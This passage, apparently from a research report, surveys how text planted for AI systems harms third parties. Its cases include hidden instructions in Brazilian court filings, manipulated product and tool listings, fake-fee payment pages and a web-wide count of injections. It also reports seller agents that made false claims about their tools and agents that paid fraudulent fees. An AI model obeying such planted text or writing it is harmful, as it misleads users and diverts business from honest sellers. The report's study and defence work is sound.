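Brazilian courts had already dealt with several such cases, and the Connecticut judge cited one of their decisions. On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Pará fined two lawyers over hidden text in a worker's claim. Tavares (2026) reports in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* that the fine was R$84,200, about a tenth of the amount at stake. The text was an instruction for an AI system to contest the claim only weakly, so it was apparently meant for a tool that the employer's lawyers might use to write their defence. The lawyers who were fined said they had wanted to protect their client from AI. According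 to an article published by OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar, the employer was in default, so there was probably no defence to weaken.

A case in Minas Gerais comes closer to an attack on a chosen victim. An appeal had hidden text on all 20 pages instructing a chatbot to favour the plaintiff in any summary and to go against the defendant, the bank BMG. The bank's lawyers found it, and on 29 May a judge fined the lawyer responsible R$8,100. Unlike a rejected job candidate, BMG received the document as a party to the case, so its lawyers could inspect it and complain to a judge who had the power to act.

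Hidden text can also go unnoticed for some time. Tavares describes a petition that a lawyer filed in São Paulo in 2025 against another bank. The court found the hidden request in it only in 2026, with the help of its own AI tools.

The bar in Paraíba suspended two lawyers while it investigated hidden commands in their petitions, according to PB Agora (*Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA*, 2026). A Supreme Court justice fined a lawyer R$5,000 for using prompt injection in a case arising from the riots of 8 January 2023, according to Maia (*Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). By November the Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to Bonin (*STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, 2026).

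All of these attempts were caught, so they are little help in estimating how many went unnoticed. None of the reports describes a ruling that went the wrong way because of hidden text. Brazil's rules make such a ruling less likely because they require a person to review AI output and forbid judges to leave a decision entirely to an automated system. But a slanted summary could still mislead a judge who doesn't check it against the filing.

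### Attacks on a chosen candidate

None of these studies or court cases shows an outsider getting a targeted job candidate rejected, and none of the experiments tested whether planted text could lower another applicant's score or worsen another author's review. In the experiments that planted text in a résumé, the hypothetical attacker was the applicant, trying to get a better result for that résumé.

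The hireEZ data offer weak evidence that applicants rarely attack one another in their résumés. The detector looked for hidden attempts to manipulate screening, so it would probably have flagged a passage disparaging a rival. All the examples the researchers published promote the applicant. But they sorted the hidden text by technique and content, and did not record whether any of it targeted someone else. They also examined only résumés, so they could not tell why any particular candidate was turned down.

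The closest experiment is another part of the audit by Roy and colleagues, in which the attacker was an employee. A simulated recruiter asked the screening model to reject a candidate even if that candidate met every requirement. The researchers tested this request only on a version of the system that checked permissions and marked the recruiter's words as a request. The models followed requests from authorised users far more often than from unauthorised ones, and one model refused every unauthorised request. Without permission rules, models followed 65 per cent of unauthorised requests to shortlist someone, but the researchers did not test requests to reject under that condition.

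This is direct injection, which needs access that an outsider lacks. An authorised employee wouldn't need to attack the system because, as the researchers point out, a model can correctly follow an administrator's order even when the order is improper. The candidate would still lose the job, although no AI system had been fooled.

An ordinary applicant also has little to gain from singling out a rival. In a pool of 200, removing one person moves everyone ranked below them up one place, while a successful injection that promotes the applicant can move them past dozens of people. An applicant has more reason to target a rival when there are only two finalists or when they have a personal grudge.

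## Sellers and brands that AI systems disparage

An AI system that answers shoppers' questions can hurt a seller by leaving out its product, ranking it below a competitor's, or making a false claim about it, such as that a kettle leaks.

Only the false statement can be defamation, which requires a claim of fact that damages somebody's reputation. An answer that omits the Birch makes no claim about it, and a low ranking is usually opinion. But omission may reduce the Birch's sales just as much. Shoppers who read that the kettle leaks can look for other reviews, but those who never hear of it have nothing to look up. The maker is also less likely to notice an omission, because an answer that recommends three good kettles and leaves out a fourth looks normal.

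If somebody plants a page claiming that the Birch is dangerous, an assistant may leave the Birch out of its answer without saying why. The page could be defamatory even though the answer contains no false statement.

### Invented cameras on Bing and Perplexity

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) reports tests of planted text on two AI search products, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The three researchers, at ETH Zürich, put 50 pages of invented cameras, books and news stories on their own web domain and planted text on some of them. They then asked the assistants to recommend something from that domain, which they had to name because the pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find. Shoppers rarely phrase a request that way, so the results might differ in normal use.

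The basic test compared two similar cameras. With no planted text, Bing always recommended both. After the researchers planted text on the page for camera A, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend A as camera B. Bing had already been recommending A every time, so the whole effect was a loss for B. If Bing still recommended A every time, it must have recommended B only about 40 per cent of the time.

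The researchers also had Bing compare their invented cameras with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0 per cent of the time without planted text and 59.4 per cent of the time with it. It recommended the real cameras 57.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers increased the number of pages with planted text from one to three, Bing recommended all the cameras less often, including the real ones.

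In those tests, the attacker planted text on its own product's page. Nestaas and colleagues also tested whether text on one page could suppress other sites. They invented several news outlets, including the Nachmittag Post, and on a separate page planted text that favoured the Post and discredited the rest. Bing cited only the Post in at most 25 per cent of trials, compared with success rates of 95 to 100 per cent for text on the favoured product's own page. The method worked significantly more often on Perplexity. In another version, the researchers targeted only the Post and were able to suppress it.

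That version comes closest to sabotage. It would also be hard to trace, even for a victim who checked every cited source, because in 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Bing, the answer did not mention the page that held the planted text.

One test used an ordinary search about a real organisation, the researchers' own laboratory. They added a footnote to the lab's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, falsely claiming that this page was the only reliable source about the lab. Perplexity's default model repeated the claim in all eight trials in which it read the page. In seven of them it did not cite the lab's official website, although that was the top search result. Claude 3 Opus, also used through Perplexity, repeated the claim in all seven trials. It cited the official website in five, but in four of those it did so to warn that the site could not be trusted. Few other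 pages discuss a university lab, so a famous camera brand might be harder to discredit.

### Plugins and competing attackers

Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, outside services that a chatbot can call, such as a news feed or a flight search. The chatbot chooses among them partly from descriptions that their makers write. A manipulated description made a chatbot up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a plugin as a comparable competitor, and in some cases raised the plugin's selection rate from zero to over 90 per cent.

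Ordinary praise was not enough to make the AI system choose the plugin, but wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its competitors were. One of the researchers' descriptions accused every other provider of serious wrongdoing. Competitors would lose business because of the accusation, though the user would often see neither it nor the reason for the choice.

If planted text works, rivals have a reason to plant their own. The researchers had four listings compete and varied how many of them carried planted text. The result was a prisoner's dilemma, in which planting text generally helped a seller against its competitors, but when several sellers did it, all of them did worse than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it met several attacks at once. Similarly, in the plugin tests, once several news plugins made manipulative claims, Claude went back to a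 neutral one or chose none.

Nestaas and colleagues conclude that a seller has an incentive to plant text in its listing however many rivals have already done so. The differences printed on their charts appear to show an exception, because the last of the four sellers to plant text lost recommendations by doing so. With Claude 3 Opus that loss was almost total, which suggests that the model had been favouring the one listing without planted text. Honest sellers may therefore do better when so many rivals cheat that the assistant detects it.

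The researchers told the affected companies about their findings in March 2024, and Microsoft began building extra protections. The companies have since replaced all of these models, so the study is evidence of what was possible in 2024, not of how often planted text works now.

### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is marketers' term for writing web content so that AI systems favour it. Much of it is ordinary advertising. Several research groups tested manipulative forms of GEO in 2026, but most of the groups measured how much the promoted product gained and not what other products lost.

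*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing a product description and counted an edit as successful if the product moved up a list. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 shopping requests with specific requirements, then rewrote one seller's page at a time to make an unsuitable product look suitable. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) took real search results for 225 products and replaced the main brand on some pages with an invented one. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani (2026) added one neutral mention of an invented brand to an informative article.

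*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) is an exception because it reports what happened to an established brand when one challenger started using generative engine optimization (GEO). The paper describes the challenger's text as standard marketing language, but one of the examples it gives of that text is an invented clinical citation.

| Study | Gain for the promoted product | Effect on other sellers |
|---|---|---|
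| Nimase and colleagues | About one place in a list of ten, for the best ordinary rewrites | No separate figure |
| Wen and colleagues | Place in the top three rose from 3.4 to 79.6 per cent of answers (Gemma 4 31B) | A best-matching product stayed in the top three in 67.9 per cent of answers, down from 71.2 |
| Luo and Chen | Appeared in 13.3 to 73.8 per cent of answers, depending on the model | No separate figure for the attack |
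| Kriplani | Appeared in up to 62.7 per cent of answers | No separate figure |
| *Incumbent Advantage* | Chosen in 81 per cent of trials | The established brand fell from 100 to 19 per cent |

The results from Wen and colleagues give some idea of which products lose out when an unsuitable one enters the top three. With Gemma, an unsuitable product displaced another in about 76 more answers out of every 100, but the share of answers with a best match in the top three fell by only about three points, so the displaced product was usually a weaker match. The best match probably lost first place more often than it dropped out of the top three, because the share of answers whose top recommendation broke one of the shopper's requirements rose from 16.9 to 75.6 per cent.

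Luo and Chen tested the widest range of commercial models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, so a larger model was not necessarily safer. On average, models recommended an invented name 81.7 per cent of the time for restaurants and 22.8 per cent for phones and computers. They were least likely to do so when they already had information about the real brands, so a neighbourhood restaurant has less protection than a famous phone maker.

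Those rates come from altering the top three search results. A single altered page worked on the most vulnerable models 27 per cent of the time when it was the first result, and between 1 and 4 per cent of the time when it was lower. Reaching first place may not be hard, since 52.4 per cent of the first results came from forums, blogs and other sites where any account holder can post.

The experiment is better evidence of how an invented brand benefits than of how much a real brand loses. Luo and Chen replaced the real brand's name on the altered pages, which a rival could not do on someone else's website. When they left the real names in place and added a promotional paragraph instead, the attack was weaker on average.

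*GEO-BENCH* is a poor guide to current assistants because its main ranking model, Llama-3.1-8B, is small and dates from 2024. *SafeGEO* used newer models. The most robust of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still put the unsuitable product in its top three 72.6 per cent of the time with manipulated text, compared with 4.6 per cent with an honest rewrite. But both studies supplied the manipulated text to the model. On the open web, a seller would first have to get its page into the search results.

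### Losses that nobody intended

A brand can disappear from an answer without any attack. In one version of the *Incumbent Advantage* experiment, software first selected the products whose descriptions best matched the request, and a language model then chose among them. The established brand's description matched poorly, ranking 8.5 out of 10 on average. The model recommended the brand every time when the software gave it all ten products, but never when the software gave it only five, because the brand was never among them. A company in that position could suspect sabotage when the cause was a setting in the operator's software.

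Defences can also harm honest sellers. Luo and Chen tried two filters that accept a recommendation only if it agrees with what models already know or with other models' answers. The filters reduced the attack's success, but only by also suppressing 52 to 79 per cent of legitimate recommendations. Little-known sellers would presumably suffer most, because models know least about them.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, report a more precise defence. It demotes pages that look rewritten to suit an AI system and guides the model in choosing which of the remaining pages to rely on. Average attack success fell from 50.32 to 6.20 per cent, while the systems kept 94.12 per cent of their use of honest evidence. The loss of about 6 per cent is small by comparison, but it affects honest pages.

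### Why so few tests measure demotion

None of these 2026 benchmarks reports how often planted text can get a chosen competitor removed or disparaged. One reason may be ethical. Nestaas and colleagues made sure that none of their public pages described a real company as dangerous, and Kriplani used invented brands partly to avoid manipulating real ones. But this explains only part of the gap, because researchers can invent a brand to disparage as easily as one to promote.

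Researchers have probably also followed market demand. In March 2026 a Chinese television programme showed GEO firms using fake reviews to get AI assistants to recommend an invented product. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a 北京青年报 investigation published that June, reported that the trade had continued. The customers it describes, many of them small or new brands, want assistants to mention them favourably and consistently. It does not describe anyone paying to have a competitor attacked.

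The lack of tests matters because disparagement may work better or worse than promotion. An assistant that readily repeats unsupported praise might be less willing to repeat an unsupported accusation. Or it might drop a product at the first hint of danger, since the user loses little if it recommends something else. The promotion results don't show which is more common.

### False claims about an invented marketer

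Reboot Online, a marketing agency, tested how AI models respond to false accusations. Its search director, Oliver Sissons, describes the test in *Negative GEO experiment* on the agency's website, and the blog Black Hat GEO dates the results to January 2026. The agency invented a man called Fred Brazeal and checked that neither Google nor the main AI models had any information about him. It shortlisted ten established websites and published false profiles of Brazeal on a small number of sites. The profiles accused him of unethical marketing and mentioned legal action against him. The agency then used a tracking tool to ask 11 models the same questions several times a day.

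Several weeks later, some of the models began to cite the profiles:

| Assistant | Cited the test sites? | Treatment of the accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Yes, consistently | Included them in its account of Brazeal, with cautious phrases such as "is reported as" |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Questioned the sources and said that no reliable outlet supported the claims |
| The rest, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek | No | Did not refer to Brazeal or the test sites at any point |

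Sissons concludes that "negative GEO" is possible but hard to do at scale. The page gives no count of the answers that repeated the accusations, only the agency's word "consistently" for Perplexity. Reboot also sells GEO services, and alongside its finding that assistants trust mainstream coverage, it advertises a service that helps brands get such coverage.

In an earlier test, published in July 2025, Reboot Online planted the claim that its own chief executive was the sexiest bald man of 2025. PPC Land reports that both ChatGPT and Perplexity repeated it, even though the websites involved had little standing. ChatGPT later questioned a damaging claim, which may mean that disparagement is harder than promotion. But OpenAI could also have changed ChatGPT in the meantime, and a joke about baldness needs less checking than an allegation of misconduct.

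Reboot's test is also limited because its victim was invented. An experiment at Ahrefs, which sells search optimization tools, has the same limitation. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight company and spread three false stories about it. PPC Land reports that almost all of the eight AI platforms tested used the false stories, although the company's official FAQ denied them.

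A critique in Search Engine Journal objected that the experiment could not show how AI systems treat a brand, because the brand did not exist. The company had no history or customers, so its own website carried no more weight than the sites that contradicted it. Brazeal likewise had no genuine record that an assistant could set against the accusations. Large companies have such a record, but new businesses and private individuals may not, so these tests are more realistic for them.

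### Accusations without instructions

Reboot's profiles contained false claims but no hidden instructions, so they were what Schlichtkrull calls an attack by content, not prompt injection. Perplexity did what the user asked and reported what it found online about Brazeal. Reboot wrote the profiles for AI systems to find, so if Brazeal had been real, he would have been a third party harmed by planted text, though his case would not be included in a count of prompt injections.

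Because the sources contained no instructions, a filter for hidden commands would have found nothing to remove. Wen and colleagues tested a related defence that told models to ignore instructions in their sources. It lowered the unsuitable product's rate of reaching the top three by 2.2 points for one model and 0.5 for another, but the rate rose by 3.0 points for a third. Making the models check each important claim against supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking lowered the rate by 17.7 to 39.2 points.

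ChatGPT applied a check of this kind in Brazeal's case when it looked for support from other outlets and found none. Such a check would protect many victims of invented accusations. It could also lead an assistant to discount a true complaint about a local builder because no newspaper had covered it, leaving the next customer without a warning.

### Real businesses

Documented cases in which text planted for AI systems harmed a real business are hard to find. The best-documented complaints either have other causes or lack evidence that an assistant repeated the text.

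Seer Interactive (2026), a marketing agency, found AI systems repeating a harsh complaint about it that one person appeared to have posted on many websites in 2018. The systems did not make up the complaint, and it was not planted for AI assistants, which people did not yet use in this way then. The agency's account does not establish whether the complaint was accurate. The case suggests that repeated text can affect an answer years later, whatever its author intended.

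A Chinese court case involved clearer misconduct between competitors. According to 荔枝新闻's *关注！用AI写竞品测评引流被判赔3000* (2026), a company selling inventory software used AI to mass-produce fake reviews built around a rival's product name, with links to its own product. A court in Jiangsu ordered it to pay 3,000 yuan for unfair competition. However, the reviews were meant to divert search engine users, and the report does not mention an AI assistant repeating them.

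Two other Chinese reports describe false material about a company, but neither documents an AI answer that repeated it or a sale that the company lost. *AI投毒产业链揭秘* (楼下便利店, 2026) says that Shanghai police solved what it calls the country's first case of using AI to smear a carmaker. *AI被投毒产业链揭秘* (购机向导录, 2026) repeats a blogger's claim that one account had produced over 100 fake reviews of the Mate 90 phone before its release.

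Starbuck and Keene, who are individuals and not businesses, allege in their defamation suits that model error was the cause. Operators may instead attribute disparaging answers to web sources. When Fortune (2026) asked Google about a report on negative statements about brands in AI answers, a spokesperson disputed the report's methods and said that AI Overviews reflect what web sources say about a topic. That would also be true of an answer based on a planted page, so the explanation doesn't help a disparaged company determine whether somebody attacked it.

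The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because they would be difficult to prove. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (陈 and 朱, 2026), by two competition-law researchers at Nankai University, explains that models are opaque, their answers vary between attempts, and outsiders can't fully trace how a claim travelled from several websites into an answer. The paper argues that a single answer is not enough to show what a piece of text did, and that investigators should combine repeated tests over time with unusual citation patterns and records of who published what. A business can run the repeated tests itself, but the publishing records belong to the suspected attacker and its contractors.

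陈 and 朱 point out that copies on other websites and stored versions can keep a false claim in circulation after its author deletes the original. Removing the suspect page and asking the assistant again therefore may not show whether the page caused the harm. If the assistant still calls the Birch leaky, the deleted review may still be the reason.

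## Agents sent to the wrong tool, seller or payee

An agent may send a request to one of five weather services, hand a task to another company's agent or pay a restaurant, often before any person has seen the alternatives. The user then has no chance to ignore a slanted comparison, as a shopper reading one could. Planted text that changes the choice takes work or money from whoever the agent would otherwise have picked.

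### Listings that providers write themselves

Suppose an agent planning a trip needs tomorrow's forecast for Lisbon. Its software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs, such as the name of a city. The model then calls one of them. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that the common ways of connecting models to tools show the model only these three things. One such method is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The tool's provider writes the description, the protocol puts no limits on its content, and the model has no record of how well the tool works.

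Agents choose other agents in much the same way. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in April 2025, a company publishes an Agent Card, a file with its agent's name, description and skills. A coordinating agent fetches the card, adds its text to the model's input and decides whether to hand over the task. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales stress in *We Have All the Cards* (2026) that no human reviews the card along the way. A company can sign its card cryptographically, which confirms who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true.

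The researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public cards, about one for every 116,000. The scan could have missed agents companies list only in private registries, but it suggests few agents yet hire unfamiliar agents this way.

A provider gains traffic whenever an agent picks its tool, so tool "listings double as advertising" (Wang, 2026, *Advertising to Agents*). The model reads the listing alongside the user's request, so the listing can carry an instruction, as the kettle review did. The authority test that Zhang and colleagues applied at Amazon lets a weather service state which cities it covers, but not decide which service the agent uses.

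Praise is harder to classify as an attack, because a person would read a claim that a service offers the best forecasts as an ordinary advert. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues count exaggerated or unsupported performance claims, as well as explicit instructions, as attacks on an agent's choice. Much normal marketing would meet that definition, but the experiments suggest a reason for making it so broad, since praise can redirect a large share of a model's calls.

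### Equally good tools that lose their work

Faghih and colleagues took tasks that needed one tool and gave the model two copies of it, identical except for the description. They ran every test in both orders, because models tend to pick whichever tool comes first. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool listed in 80.2 per cent of tests and the second in 13.6 per cent, so each copy averaged about 47 per cent across the two orders. They then added one sentence to one copy's description, strongly recommending that tool. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy in 78.3 per cent of tests and the other in 10.5 per cent, so use of the unedited copy fell by more than three quarters.

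GPT-4.1 handled 78.9 per cent of the tests correctly with the added sentence, compared with 81.0 per cent when the descriptions were identical, so users would hardly have noticed the difference. Only the provider of the unedited copy was harmed.

That provider could win work back by writing in the same style, which puts honest providers under pressure to boast as well. Across ten models, a description with the strong recommendation beat the original by 81.8 to 7.3 per cent. Against a rival description that combined several kinds of edit, it got 36.8 per cent and the rival got 38.3.

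Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) used real online services in *ToolTweak*. The agent handled 100 requests in each of ten tasks, such as forecasting the weather or checking an email address, and chose among five suitable tools for each request. An attacking model repeatedly rewrote one tool's name and description based on how often the agent had picked it.

| Agent's model | Average share before | Average share after | Most that each of the four rivals could keep, on average |
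|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 6.6% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 16.5% |

The last column follows from simple arithmetic, since the rivals can share only what the promoted tool leaves. The attack figures somewhat overstate the attack's success because they come from the best of up to ten rounds. However, a fixed piece of promotional text did better than the automated attack on every model except DeepSeek's. Sneh and colleagues assume that the attacker is a legitimate provider. They note that equally good competitors can lose money where providers charge for each use.

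*MPMA* (2025) tested promotional descriptions on eight kinds of MCP server, which are programs that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol. With a DeepSeek model, the attacks succeeded about 79 per cent of the time on average, although some combinations of server and advertising style never worked. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) used instructions in tool documents to influence which tool an agent chose. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that names and descriptions also affect which Agent Card an agent selects.

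### Tools that cannot do the job

When the tools are equally good, only the rival providers lose. Wang tested what happens when the praised tool is worse. In the main experiments, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, each had to call one of two tools. Four kinds of praise, none of it verifiable, together raised a tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. Adding a verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped only about as much as adding one superlative.

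Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16 to 51 per cent and mini's from 0 to 21 per cent. In one task, the user needed to handle a 300 MB file and the praised tool accepted only 5 MB. Nano chose it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the praise. Such a choice harms the user as well as the provider of a suitable tool, though the failed task gives the user a reason to complain.

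Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, give the best evidence of who loses, because they used current agents and checked what every tool could do. They took 20 tools from a commercial store, ten offering Amazon data and ten offering Instagram data. On each platform, they ran all ten tools on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 360 questions each tool could answer. The best Amazon tool could answer 92 per cent, while four could answer none.

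The researchers then gave each tool a seller agent, which saw a real sample of the tool's output and could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. They instructed the seller only to try to get its tool selected more often. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions. The researchers repeated the experiment with five seller models.

| Model writing the descriptions | Best Amazon tool's final share (about 63% at the start) | Best Instagram tool's final share (about 80% at the start) |
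|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

The best tool lost at least ten points in seven of the ten cases. Some of that loss seems to have been fair competition. With the first four seller models, the buyers' success never ended more than seven points below where it started, and it usually rose. The lost work went to other tools that could do it, partly because the new descriptions listed more of what each tool returned. But the new descriptions also contained more claims about data that the tools mostly failed to return, so tools with honest descriptions were competing with tools whose descriptions were partly false. It is hard to tell how much of the best tool's loss came from fair competition and how much from false claims.

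Gemini 3.8 Flash did far more damage. About half of the claims in its descriptions did not appear in the sample output that the seller had seen. Its sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until the descriptions sounded alike, and the buyers took whichever tool came first for 61 to 79 per cent of questions. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from 89 to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected from choosing at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77 to 40 per cent. The buyers chose tools that could answer almost nothing between a quarter and two fifths of the time.

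Nobody had told the sellers to lie. When the researchers asked them in an added sentence to claim only what their tool returned, the exaggeration under Gemini became mild. The unmodified Gemini markets meet all three conditions for harm to a third party, although no person had decided to deceive anyone. A real store would give buyers more information, such as prices, company names and usage counts, which Tang and colleagues deliberately left out.

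### Sales diverted to another business

When an agent is buying something, the attack may harm the seller whose product the user wanted. Piet and colleagues describe a user who asks for a watch from a well-known brand. A dishonest seller plants text that makes the agent buy a copy from a less reputable brand, so the user gets a worse watch and the well-known brand loses a sale. The researchers call this outcome manipulation, because the agent still does the task it was given, but the attacker changes the result.

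*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which Microsoft researchers tested this kind of diversion. Assistants looked for restaurants or building contractors on behalf of invented customers. They could search, exchange messages with the businesses' own agents, receive offers and pay. In some runs, a manipulative description replaced a business's honest one. The researchers tried five kinds: invented credentials, invented popularity, fear about competitors, a basic prompt injection and a stronger one. The appeal to fear and the stronger injection both made false accusations against other businesses.

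Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the manipulative business, leaving the honest ones with nothing. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were also particularly susceptible to invented credentials and popularity.

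The result for Gemini is interesting because few experiments include accusations against competitors. It might mean that an accusation can work where self-praise fails, but the stronger injection also used more alarming language than the basic one, so their effects can't be separated. The main results record only what the manipulator received, so they don't measure the accused businesses' losses. All these models are at least a year old, so the results are better evidence of how much models differ than of how today's assistants would behave.

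An honest business could also lose without any manipulation. Every model chose the first offer it received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues calculate that a business was 10 to 30 times as likely to be chosen if it replied quickly rather than slowly.

Some diverted purchases would not have gone to a rival anyway. In the study of assistants that volunteer advice, Wang and colleagues also counted purchases of the two products that the attacker was not promoting. These figures come from tests in which GPT-5 played both the assistant and the user, in three different assistant environments:

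| Environment | Attacker's product, before and after | The two rivals together, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 11.8% → 88.2% | 24.3% → 1.4% |
| TGL | 23.6% → 56.9% | 22.9% → 0.7% |
| ProPerSim | 27.1% → 55.6% | 25.7% → 13.2% |

In PARE, the attacker gained 76 points but the rivals lost only 23. The other 53 points came from simulated users who would otherwise have accepted nothing. In TGL, the rivals' loss was about two thirds of the attacker's gain. An attacker's sales figures can therefore greatly overstate the damage to rivals, even when they lose nearly all their business.

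### Fake fees and a copied website

Criminals have also planted text for agents on real websites. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which news reports covered in July 2026, describes two such fraudulent campaigns. Their likely victims differed.

In the first, a website posed as the documentation for a piece of software and presented a fake $3 licence fee as a routine step. It accepted cards or a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether. Using simulated money, the security firm tested the page on an agent with payment tools and no spending limit. Four of 26 models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

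In that scheme, the user or the user's employer would lose the money. No legitimate payee would lose anything, because nobody was owed the fee. No agent is confirmed to have paid it outside the tests. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the amount the site requested. Card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet, so this doesn't prove that nobody paid. Even so, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident database entry, overstates the evidence when its AI-generated summary says that the campaigns caused financial losses.

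The second campaign did involve a legitimate business, DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. A website imitated DeBank's and contained planted text presenting the copy as the official site. An assistant that relied on this text could send the user to the fraudulent site. DeBank could lose a visitor and perhaps be blamed for any harm to the user.

None of the 26 models accepted the copy when Zscaler also gave them the real DeBank site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web pages but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the copy. A firm whose genuine website is easy to find therefore has some protection. The results come from a controlled test and don't show how many people or agents reached the copy, although Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact".

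A legitimate payee is worse off when the customer does not owe it anything yet. The supplier in the earlier invoice example could still demand payment, but a restaurant that never received an order has no debt to collect and may not know there was a customer.

### Search crawlers turned against other websites

A misdirected agent can harm an outsider even if it buys nothing. If planted text sends it to a website unrelated to its task, the site's owner may have to deal with unwanted traffic or an attack.

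The security researcher Michal Zalewski (2001) warned about this long before language models could browse. His article *Against the System*, in the hacking magazine *Phrack*, describes a test with crawlers, the programs search engines use to find pages. He published a short web page with links that could trigger an attack on a badly secured server when requested, and pointed some of them at network ports he had prepared. Over the following weeks, crawlers from AltaVista, Lycos and others collected the links, then came back and followed many of them. The test shows that crawlers would deliver the requests, but because the weaknesses were hypothetical, it doesn't show that they broke into anyone's server. Zalewski worried that a single page could aim crawlers at thousands of sites.

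The third party here is the owner of the targeted site. The crawlers were designed to follow links automatically. An agent built on a language model may refuse a suspicious request, but one that complies can do more harm than a crawler, because it may be able to log in or submit forms.

Zalewski thought the page's author was the obvious person to blame, but expected that victims would often fail to identify the author. Many crawlers kept no record of where they had found a link, and weeks could pass before they followed it. He predicted that crawler developers would have to filter out malicious links or compensate victims, but doubted that any filter could catch every such link. A website could ask crawlers to stay away, but it would then disappear from some search results. A shop that blocked every AI agent would similarly lose the customers that some of those agents bring.

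## What has been found on the web so far

Experiments show what planted text can do, but they don't measure how often people plant it. Several security teams have searched the web for real examples and found thousands. Most would harm an AI system's operator or user, and most of the rest promote whoever wrote them. None of the teams reports a category of text meant to make an AI system disparage the writer's rivals.

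### One injection per 100,000 web addresses

The largest of these searches, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The researchers searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and reviewed the matches, partly by hand. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

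That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one injection per 100,000 addresses. Some pages held several, so the rate for affected pages is lower, about one in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 websites, or about one website in 87,000.

The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 on 11,722 pages. They searched only for servers that matched injection phrases, so the extra cases help to describe injections but not to calculate how common they are.

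Probably far fewer than 15,387 people are responsible for the injections. Fifty-four templates, each a set wording with small variations, account for 95 per cent of them. One template appeared on 1,018 websites, half of all those affected, which suggests copied software or a shared owner more than a thousand separate decisions. Other templates appeared on hundreds of pages of a single site.

The rate is also a poor guide to how often an AI assistant encounters an injection, because assistants don't pick pages at random. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and much more common on domains ranked below the top 100,000, so an assistant that mostly reads well-known sites should encounter fewer of them. But job listings and shopping, where people compete, were among the topics with higher rates even on some popular sites.

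In the kettle example, the attacker posted a review on somebody else's website. Such cases were rare in the archive. Website operators wrote 80.6 per cent of the injections. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that other people supply to a platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. Only 220 injections, or 1.8 per cent, were in comments and other user posts. That is one per 5.5 million addresses. Many pages don't accept comments, so the rate among those that do must be higher.

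### Who would lose if the text worked

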